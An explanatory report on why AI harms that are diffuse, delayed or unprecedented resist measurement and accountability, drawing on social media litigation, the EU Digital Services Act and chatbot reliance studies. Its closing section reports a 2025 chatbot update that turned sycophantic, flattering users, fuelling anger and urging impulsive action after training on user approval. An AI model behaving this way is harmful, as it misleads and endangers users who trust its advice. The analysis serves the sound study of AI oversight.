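# Monitoring and accountability for AI risks that are hard to quantify

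## What makes an AI risk hard to quantify, and what monitoring and accountability require

Many of the risks from general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, coding agents and image generators, cannot be quantified. A bank can add up its losses to fraudsters who use cloned voices, but nobody can yet measure how years of daily advice from a chatbot affect people's judgement. There are also no past cases from which to estimate the yearly chance that an AI system helps to start a pandemic.

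Older safety systems developed around counts, such as crashes per million flights or side effects per thousand doses. Monitoring means measuring the same thing repeatedly by a fixed method and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. Accountability means that a person or organisation has a duty to provide information and explanations to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. Both are far easier when there is a number to compare with last year's, or a threshold, which is a level set in advance that triggers a stated action.

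### Four obstacles to counting

A harm is diffuse when it is spread over so many people that no single instance stands out. A petrol pump that gives each driver a spoonful too little can cost a city a lot of money over a year, but no single driver loses enough to complain about. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives a more serious example. After the 1986 reactor fire at Chernobyl, projections put premature cancer deaths at about 4,000 among the roughly five million people who received lower doses of radiation. That is fewer than one in a thousand, in a population where many people would get cancer anyway.

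Those deaths also come long after the event that caused them, as skin cancer at sixty can follow sunburn at ten. This delay is a particular problem for AI because developers replace their models often, so the system that did the damage may be out of service before anyone looks for it.

Many harms also have several possible causes. For example, a child's marks might drop in the same term that the child gets a new phone, changes schools and goes through their parents' divorce. Attribution means showing that a given system or company caused a harm, or a stated share of it, and this requires a way to separate the effects of the possible causes.

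Other risks are hard to quantify because the event has never happened, so there is no data on how often it occurs. A town below the first dam of a new design cannot look up how often such dams burst, and years without a failure give only an upper bound on the probability. If experts cannot agree on the probability, or on a model for estimating it, they face deep uncertainty. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, who calls unprecedented large-scale harms of this kind "algorithmic black swans", argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify.

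These obstacles often occur together, and they affect firms' incentives as well as the measurement of risk. People rarely seek compensation for harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 independent experts, notes that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms have these features.

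### How large a study has to be

Take a harm that strikes 1 person in 1,000 each year, and suppose that using AI raises the rate by a tenth, to 1.1 in 1,000. A rule of thumb from medical statistics, which Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended that his colleagues learn by heart, gives the size of study that would find the rise:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each of two groups, users and non-users, p is the rate of the harm, and d is the difference between the groups. The 16 is a rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 holds the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of catching a difference that is really there. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, n comes to about 1.6 million people per group. (Lehr takes p as the average of the two rates, which makes it nearer 1.7 million, but he offers the rule only as a rough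 approximation.)

The number is so large because counts vary by chance. The expected count is 1,600 cases among 1.6 million non-users and 1,760 among 1.6 million users. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 58 through chance alone, so an excess of 160 is a little under three times that variation. In a study with 10,000 people in each group, the expected counts would be 10 and 11, a difference that chance could easily produce.

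Because the formula squares d, the required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Halving the rise quadruples the sample, to about 6.4 million people per group. If the harm is ten times rarer and the rise is still a tenth of the baseline risk, the study needs 16 million per group. Detecting a doubling of the original risk would take only about 24,000 per group. Studies of ordinary size can therefore rule out large effects on uncommon harms, but a finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out small ones.

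The added risk is small for each person, but if 1.2 billion people use AI, a 10% increase would harm 120,000 people on top of the roughly 1.2 million who would suffer this harm anyway.

An analyst with a full count of cases would readily detect an effect of this size. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* includes a companion rule for whole populations: against a known background, an excess stands out once it exceeds four times the square root of the background count. For 1.2 million expected cases, that threshold is about 4,400. An excess of 120,000 is some 27 times larger.

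This depends on knowing the background, meaning how many people would have suffered anyway. If that estimate is off by a tenth, the error is as big as the whole effect, and more data of the same kind does not correct it. There is also no full count of most AI harms. Bengio and colleagues find too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge how well developers' current practices reduce risk.

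### Baselines, and comparison groups that disappear

The baseline is how often the harm would occur without the AI system. An increase in the harm as AI use spreads is not enough to establish this baseline, because other things change over the same period. If the rate of a condition rises from 1.0 to 1.1 per 1,000 over three years, some or all of the increase may be due to a recession, changes in how doctors diagnose the condition, or people's greater willingness to report it.

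The usual remedy is a comparison group of similar people who lived through the same years without the technology. If their rate rose by 0.07 while the users' rate rose by 0.1, only 0.03 can be attributed to AI, provided that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold because people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been lonelier, busier or more ambitious than the rest.

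When nearly everyone adopts a technology, researchers soon lose their comparison group. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, and that more than half the population uses it in some countries. The remaining non-users become less and less typical, and AI still affects them through teachers, employers and friends who use it. Studies also need larger samples if people counted as non-users have started using AI. If four fifths of the "non-user" group have done so, the visible difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth of the true one, and the sample needed grows 25-fold, to about 40 million per group.

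Researchers can partly work around this. They can compare countries, since adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remains below 10%, though those countries differ from high-adoption countries in almost every other way. They can also compare heavy with light use. The cleanest design is for a developer to release a feature to a random half of its users first, but this measures the effect of that feature, not the effect of having AI available at all. It also depends on the developer being willing to run the experiment and share the result. Researchers cannot collect a pre-adoption baseline once adoption has happened.

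### Accountability without a number

People use "accountability" loosely for almost any kind of good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union public bodies, but the definition applies equally well when the actor is a company and the forum is a court, regulator, parliament or journalist.

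Two of his choices matter for AI. He includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the one asking the questions can impose them. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and leave that to parliament. He also says transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A developer that publishes a long safety document meets his test only if some body has the standing to question the developer and the developer could face consequences for its answers.

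Each step has a different problem when nobody can count the harm. A company can inform the forum only of what it has recorded. In the example above, the 120,000 extra victims can't be told apart from the 1.2 million who would have suffered anyway, so an honest company could report that it knows of no incidents. Developers also hold most of the information that does exist. They know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this stays undisclosed.

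An explanation is partly a claim about causes. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen (2015), who describes accountability as involving "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". When a harm has several possible causes, the company can point to the others, perhaps correctly, and a forum without a comparison group has no good way to test that claim. Bovens adds what he calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders struggle to work out who did what. With AI, the contributors are spread across different firms, since one company trains the model, another builds an application on it, and a third deploys the application to users, who do unforeseen things with it.

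A forum can judge a level of harm too high only if someone has set a limit beforehand and measured the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI largely decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating those decisions before release.

Consequences are also harder to impose when a risk is hard to quantify, because fines and damages tend to scale with harm and courts want proof of cause. Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact. After a slow harm, the people who made the decision may have left the company, and after a catastrophe, no penalty could be proportionate. He does allow that actors who expect a bad verdict will adjust in advance, but that expectation has little effect on an actor who is confident that nobody will ever be able to show the harm.

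A forum can avoid part of this problem by judging conduct instead of damage. In Bovens's account, an actor may have to report on procedures as well as outcomes. A regulator could therefore ask whether a company looked for a harm, by what method and for how long, and what it did with the result, all without counting victims. A duty to look helps only if the method can detect the harm, and it could become mere paperwork. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments have rarely guided decisions about risk in advance, and some have degraded into largely procedural requirements.

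### Acting early or waiting

Governments also have to decide when to act on such risks, a difficulty Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench rules that are useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society open to serious harm. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws take years and evidence about social effects arrives slowly. One of their examples is rules that use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra precautions. Developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computing power when the model answers a question, so such rules may target the wrong quantity.

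David Collingridge described an older form of this problem, which he called the "dilemma of control", in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He used the car as an example. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time those were obvious, too many other things depended on the car to change it easily.

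In the *International AI Safety Report*'s version, people may come to harm while governments wait, whereas in Collingridge's the technology becomes entrenched. Neither version spells out that waiting may also make the evidence worse, because the comparison group is disappearing. The case for holding off until the data are conclusive assumes that time brings better data, which may be false for a diffuse harm from a technology on its way to universal use. Collecting a baseline is the one step that gets harder every year, and doing it early commits a government to very little.

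Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it, both at little cost. Croy objects that this still depends on prediction. In 1908, early in the car's history, nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor air quality, so nobody could have worked out what easy correction would cost or how much of it to pay for. He would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development. The objection seems weaker for AI than for the early car, because researchers have already named many of the harms worth watching for, and most chatbot conversations pass through a company's own computers, where the company can record them and change the model. It applies fully to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them and people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

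Since 1980, societies have also controlled technology better than the strongest form of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits industrial democracies with success against pollution, where even new technologies did their damage through familiar flows of material and energy. It also credits them with success in civil aviation and nuclear power, where catastrophic failures are rare and hard to calculate. Both industries have a limited number of facilities or standard designs, technically competent operators and several layers of protection, and they track small failures closely enough to learn about large ones. The article finds risks harder to manage when the causal mechanism is newly identified, when much depends on how people and institutions respond, or when the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined capability. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people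 consult on any subject is more like these harder cases than like a nuclear power station.

### Accumulative risk and the charge of neglect

Accumulative risk is risk that builds up through repeated uses or decisions, each of them acceptable on its own. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in their position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work tends to miss it. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who samples individual replies would approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and offer more like them, until the user finds it hard to consider others.

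They use "trajectory neglect" to describe how people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they attend to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. A slow shift in someone's confidence leaves nothing to copy and inspect, unlike a dangerous answer. Causes are also hard to separate, since a person who grows more isolated while using an assistant may be harmed by it, turning to it for relief, or both. Measuring such harms requires choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline, which a test of single outputs avoids.

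This is a convincing account of what output tests can and cannot establish, but the claim about neglect has less support. Li and colleagues do not measure how safety researchers divide their time, and Kolt made nearly the opposite complaint, that well-documented harms such as biased algorithms had drawn significant resources and large-scale societal harms far fewer. The two complaints are easier to reconcile than they look, because Kolt's neglected harms include the slow distortion of social values as well as sudden disasters, and in both accounts attention goes to harms that are easy to identify. They differ on whether a vivid hypothetical catastrophe counts as easy to identify, and neither settles the question with data.

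Li and colleagues argue that lower visibility does not make a harm less significant, but they do not treat it as evidence of harm. They use the comparison with social media to suggest mechanisms to investigate. A change in a user is not necessarily harmful, since advice is supposed to change people and some studies find that AI companions reduce loneliness, at least temporarily. An assessor therefore has to name the adverse outcome and then show its relationship to AI use. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a new technology could call it an "accumulative risk", and a lack of visible victims would never count against the claim.

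Li and colleagues expect the objection that long studies are costly and could delay useful products. They answer that the evidence required should be in proportion to the AI's role, with more for a persistent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting a harmful pattern across months of conversation requires someone to keep and read those conversations, and this safety measure can become a surveillance system. They ask for consent, limited retention and narrow processing, which also limit what a monitor can see.

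For any particular AI risk, these difficulties come down to a handful of practical questions:

- What does anyone actually measure? It may be the harm itself or only an indicator, a measured quantity that serves as a sign of a risk nobody can measure directly.
- Who holds the data, and can an outsider check them?
- How long is the lag? Detection lag runs from an event to its discovery by the responsible company, and disclosure lag from that discovery to notice to the authorities or the public. A company can be quick at one and slow at the other.
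- Who has to answer, and to which forum?
- What followed: a penalty, a changed product, a new rule, or nothing?

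## Social media harms: from early warnings to settlements

Social media is the only case in which an alleged diffuse harm from algorithmic systems has led from early warnings to payment. Apps such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube use algorithms to choose what each person sees next, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle claims by US states that it had made the apps addictive to children and misled the public about their safety (Fortune, 2026). The psychologist Jean Twenge's article *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (2017), one of the most widely read early warnings, had appeared nine years earlier, and researchers still disagreed about how much harm, if any, the average teenager had suffered.

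| Date | Event | Years since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Twenge's article appears in *The Atlantic* | – |
| January 2019 | A study of over 350,000 adolescents finds a very weak link with well-being | 1.4 |
| September 2021 | *The Wall Street Journal* publishes leaked Meta research | 2.7 |
| October 2022 | The EU adopts the Digital Services Act | 1.1 |
| October 2023 | US states sue Meta | 1.0 |
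| November 2024 | Platforms publish their first EU risk assessments | 1.1 |
| March 2026 | A Los Angeles jury returns the first verdict for a young user | 1.3 |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with 47 states | 0.4 |

### What the studies found

Twenge's argument started from a rise in reported distress among teenagers. In a school survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the share of high-school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. Smartphones became nearly universal in the same decade, but the pandemic and a greater willingness to report distress may also have contributed to the rise.

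*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) used three large surveys to compare teenagers with one another, and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020) that this analysis combined television, gaming and social media, and combined boys with girls. Haidt puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would account for 4% of the variation, ten times the earlier figure but still a small share.

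Neither correlation establishes a cause, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more. Experiments avoid that problem by assigning people at random to stop using an app. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid about 35,000 users to take a break before the 2020 US election. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations compared with one week off. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04, and most of it came from women under 25, according to an exploratory analysis. Ferguson (2024), in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link with Mental Health*, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague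 Zach Rausch objected that he had combined breaks of several weeks with breaks of a few days, when people may feel withdrawal.

Surveys and experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Surveys capture the effects of years of use, but also everything else that differs between heavy and light users, and teenagers' poor recall of their own screen time makes the results less accurate. Experiments isolate the effect of stopping, but usually for only a few weeks, often in adults, and with participants who know which group they are in. They also take one person off a network while their friends stay on it, so if social media does harm by changing how a whole school socialises, they will detect little of that harm.

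Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer to measuring that group effect in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at those that did not yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is good evidence that Facebook caused the decline, but it comes from college students using an early version that barely resembled today's algorithmic feeds.

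By a rough calculation that assumes girls' distress follows a bell curve, the rise from 36% to 57% in the CDC survey corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. A shift of 0.085 standard deviations would account for about a sixth of that and would raise the share from 36% to about 39%, or roughly a quarter of a million more distressed girls in American high schools.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Beyens and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent*, questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After passively browsing, 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse and 44% no different. If the 46% each gained 0.1 standard deviations and the 10% each lost 0.46, the average effect would be zero, even though one teenager in ten felt considerably worse. The study was small and recorded passing moods,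 so it cannot show who suffers lasting harm. Li and colleagues want population averages reported alongside changes within individual users, but warn that badly designed subgroup analysis also produces unreliable findings.

The US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Experiments since then are more consistent with a small average harm, probably larger for some young women, than with no harm or with Twenge's account of a damaged generation.

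### Europe's duty to look for harm

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to many online services even though that dispute is unresolved. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties form a sequence.

Article 34 requires each company to assess the "systemic risks" from its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The Act lists four groups of risk:

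- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors, and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommendation algorithms and advertising affect that risk. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as changing the design or the algorithm.

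Under Article 37, an independent auditor paid by the company checks its compliance every year and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. Article 40 gives access to the company's data to regulators, and to researchers vetted by a national regulator who are studying systemic risks or the measures against them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

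The first assessments were due in August 2023, but the public saw them only in November 2024, after the audits. Most companies scored each risk for severity and likelihood, then scored it again after allowing for their safeguards. These scores reflect how a company ranks its risks, but they do not estimate how many teenagers sleep badly or become depressed because of an app. In 2025, a coalition called the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group reviewed the reports and found too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design and too little data to show whether the safeguards worked. An auditor has trouble filling that gap because the Act does not say how much harm can remain if a safeguard is to count as "effective". Vetted researchers might fill it, but the detailed rules for their access to internal data took effect only in October 2025.

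Enforcement has moved fastest when it did not require measuring harm. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission objected that the company had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers. In February 2026 the Commission turned to the harder subject of design, issuing a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how much time minors spent on the app at night.

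### What the American states had to prove

In the United States, the decisive evidence came from Meta's internal documents. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal slides about Instagram and teenagers. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This was weaker scientific evidence than the published studies because it relied on girls' own accounts of cause and had no comparison group. Meta also pointed out that many teenagers in the same research said Instagram helped them. But the slides were strong evidence of what the company had been told. The states' investigation followed from these reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

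The states sued Meta on 24 October 2023. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), they alleged that the company had misled the public about its platforms' dangers, in breach of consumer protection law, and had collected data on children under 13, in breach of federal privacy law. Meta disputed both claims. A deception claim depends on what a company told the public and what it knew at the time, so the states could argue it without showing what share of teenage depression Instagram causes. They also focused on Meta's design and statements. Pathway's *Meta agrees to huge settlement in California court case* (2026) reports that this let them bypass Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

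Penalties for deception do not depend on measured injury either. California, for example, allows up to $2,500 per violation. Such penalties can add up across millions of users, which helps explain why Meta claimed that the four states at trial wanted as much as $1.4 trillion. The states put the figure closer to $200 billion.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly acknowledged. In late 2021, Meta reported that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment. In an internal survey from the same year, which the states cited in their complaint, about 28% of users said they had witnessed bullying there in the past week. These figures can both be true, partly because the first counts views and the second counts users. If one view in 2,000 is of bullying,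 a teenager who sees 95 posts a day has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one such post in a week. A parent who saw only the public figure would have had little idea how many users witnessed bullying. The survey also counted whatever users regarded as bullying, while the public figure counted only posts that broke Meta's rules.

On 30 June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case before trial (California Attorney General, *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, 2026). Trial opened on 18 August. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that in the second week the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, and accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers used it. It also reports that the judge approved the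 settlement hours after the parties filed it on 26 August. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, never testified.

### The settlement and the other trials

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the terms of the settlement. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must stop showing them counts of likes, offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. These terms all regulate Meta's conduct without setting a target for teenagers' mental health.

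Published totals differ because they count different things. *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) gives a maximum of $16.68 billion. The $17.1 billion total is higher by about the $459.3 million that Pathway reports for older privacy claims over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Florida rejected the settlement as too small and is still suing. Spread evenly over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

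The states will collect about $5 billion of Meta's settlement only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and make matching payments. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok then agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle. These clauses address the problem that teenagers who reach a limit on one app can open another, but they also give the states a financial interest in spreading terms that no court has tested. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers doubt the terms would have survived a constitutional challenge if imposed by law or court order.

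Individual plaintiffs face a harder task than the states because they have to connect the apps to their own injuries. One plaintiff, a young woman known as K.G.M., has done so before a jury in Los Angeles, which found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded her $6 million. Because the verdict concerned one person and drew on evidence about her own history, it does not establish an average effect, and a near-zero average would not refute her claim. Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district also settled. By November YouTube had reportedly agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion, according to NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma*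 (2026).

The largest penalty came in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

Internal documents therefore supported much of the case that population statistics could not, but they did so by changing the question from how much harm occurred to whether the company had been honest. The first question remained unanswered, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that settling early keeps executives off the stand and internal papers out of public view. In Bovens's terms, the company faced a consequence before it had finished explaining its conduct.

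This route to accountability also penalises companies for studying whether their products cause harm. Court filings unsealed in 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work. The plaintiffs called this burying evidence, while Meta said the method was flawed. Either way, a company that never runs such a study has no findings that could leak, which is a good argument for a European-style duty to assess risks. The settlement partly addresses the problem. Meta will share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, IAPP reports, but teenagers who consent may differ from those who do not.

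### How far the comparison with newer AI goes

Chatbots are hard to judge for the same reasons as social media. Use is repeated and personalised, effects differ between people, and the company holds the records. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the feedback may be tighter with chatbots, though they have no measured effects to support this. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection and, with memory switched on, draw on what the user said last month. Lawmakers have already applied some social media remedies to chatbots. A California law of September 2026 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq.

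Evidence of harm may be harder to gather for AI than it was for social media. The CDC's school survey had been running since 1991, so researchers had a baseline for teenage sadness from before Instagram existed. No comparable series tracks how well people reason without help or how much they rely on a machine's advice. Facebook also reached colleges in stages, which made possible the best causal study of its effects, whereas ChatGPT opened to the public in most countries at once.

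The legal comparison is also imperfect. The states had to work around a law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot, whose answers come from the company's own system. However, the case against Meta depended on years of internal research and on insiders willing to disclose it. Developers would also replace their models several times in nine years, though limits on hours and notifications would still apply because they cover the app.

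## Emotional reliance on chatbots and what conversation logs can show

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and most of the results were good.

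### How an over-agreeable model passed its tests

OpenAI's checks included automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, and hands-on trials by experienced staff. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and compare their reactions with those of people on the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though company researchers were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

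Users' approval had probably also helped cause the fault. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The April update added scores from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then treated much the same kind of approval as evidence that the model was ready, although a model trained to please people will tend to do well on such a test. *30th April 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

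OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the reversal followed users' complaints. Detection took only about three days, probably because flattery is visible in a single reply and the change was sudden enough for users to compare one week with the next. Users would have had no such contrast if ten successive updates had each made the model slightly more agreeable.

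OpenAI's account contains no estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice. The company promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when its only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. That lets it act on a harm nobody can count, but the company still decides how much concern is enough to block a launch.

### What OpenAI's published rates count

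Six months later, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the shares can be converted into numbers of people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
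|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The 560,000 figure covers anyone whose messages show the signs, whatever their reason for using the chatbot. Windows Central misread it as the number of people seeking mental health help from the chatbot.

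None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because OpenAI published no baseline for the same people. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even without chatbots. The attachment figure is different because attachment to ChatGPT could not exist without it, but the harm still depends on what the attachment replaces. For example, someone who gives up their friends for a chatbot loses more than someone who had no friends to begin with.

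OpenAI counts these signs with automated classifiers, whose mistakes matter more when the signs are rare. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and that the classifier caught 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would add another 240,000. OpenAI would then report 560,000 people, the same as the published figure, but more than four in ten of them would be false alarms and 80,000 real cases would be missing. OpenAI says that it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and that small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly.

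Outsiders cannot work out how large the error is, because OpenAI holds the conversations, defines the categories and chooses what to publish. OpenAI also warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with these. Without a fixed method, a rise from 0.15% to 0.2% next year might reflect more attachment or a change in the classifier.

The same announcement reported that an update to GPT-5, by then the default model, had cut unsatisfactory replies by about 80% in conversations that showed emotional reliance. In a harder test on over 1,000 such conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These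 results are evidence about the chatbot's replies, which could improve a great deal while the number of people who depend on the chatbot stays the same.

### A four-week trial

A randomised trial can give stronger evidence about causes. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

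People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it, and seeing less of other people, even after the researchers controlled for each person's starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk (average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28), and those whose month was going badly may have talked more.

The random comparisons are stronger evidence about causes, but on a narrower question. For the same amount of use, people with either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. These results still need care because the voices also affected how long people talked, with 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time spent removes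 any effect that works through longer use, and someone who talks for ten minutes by voice may differ from someone who types for ten.

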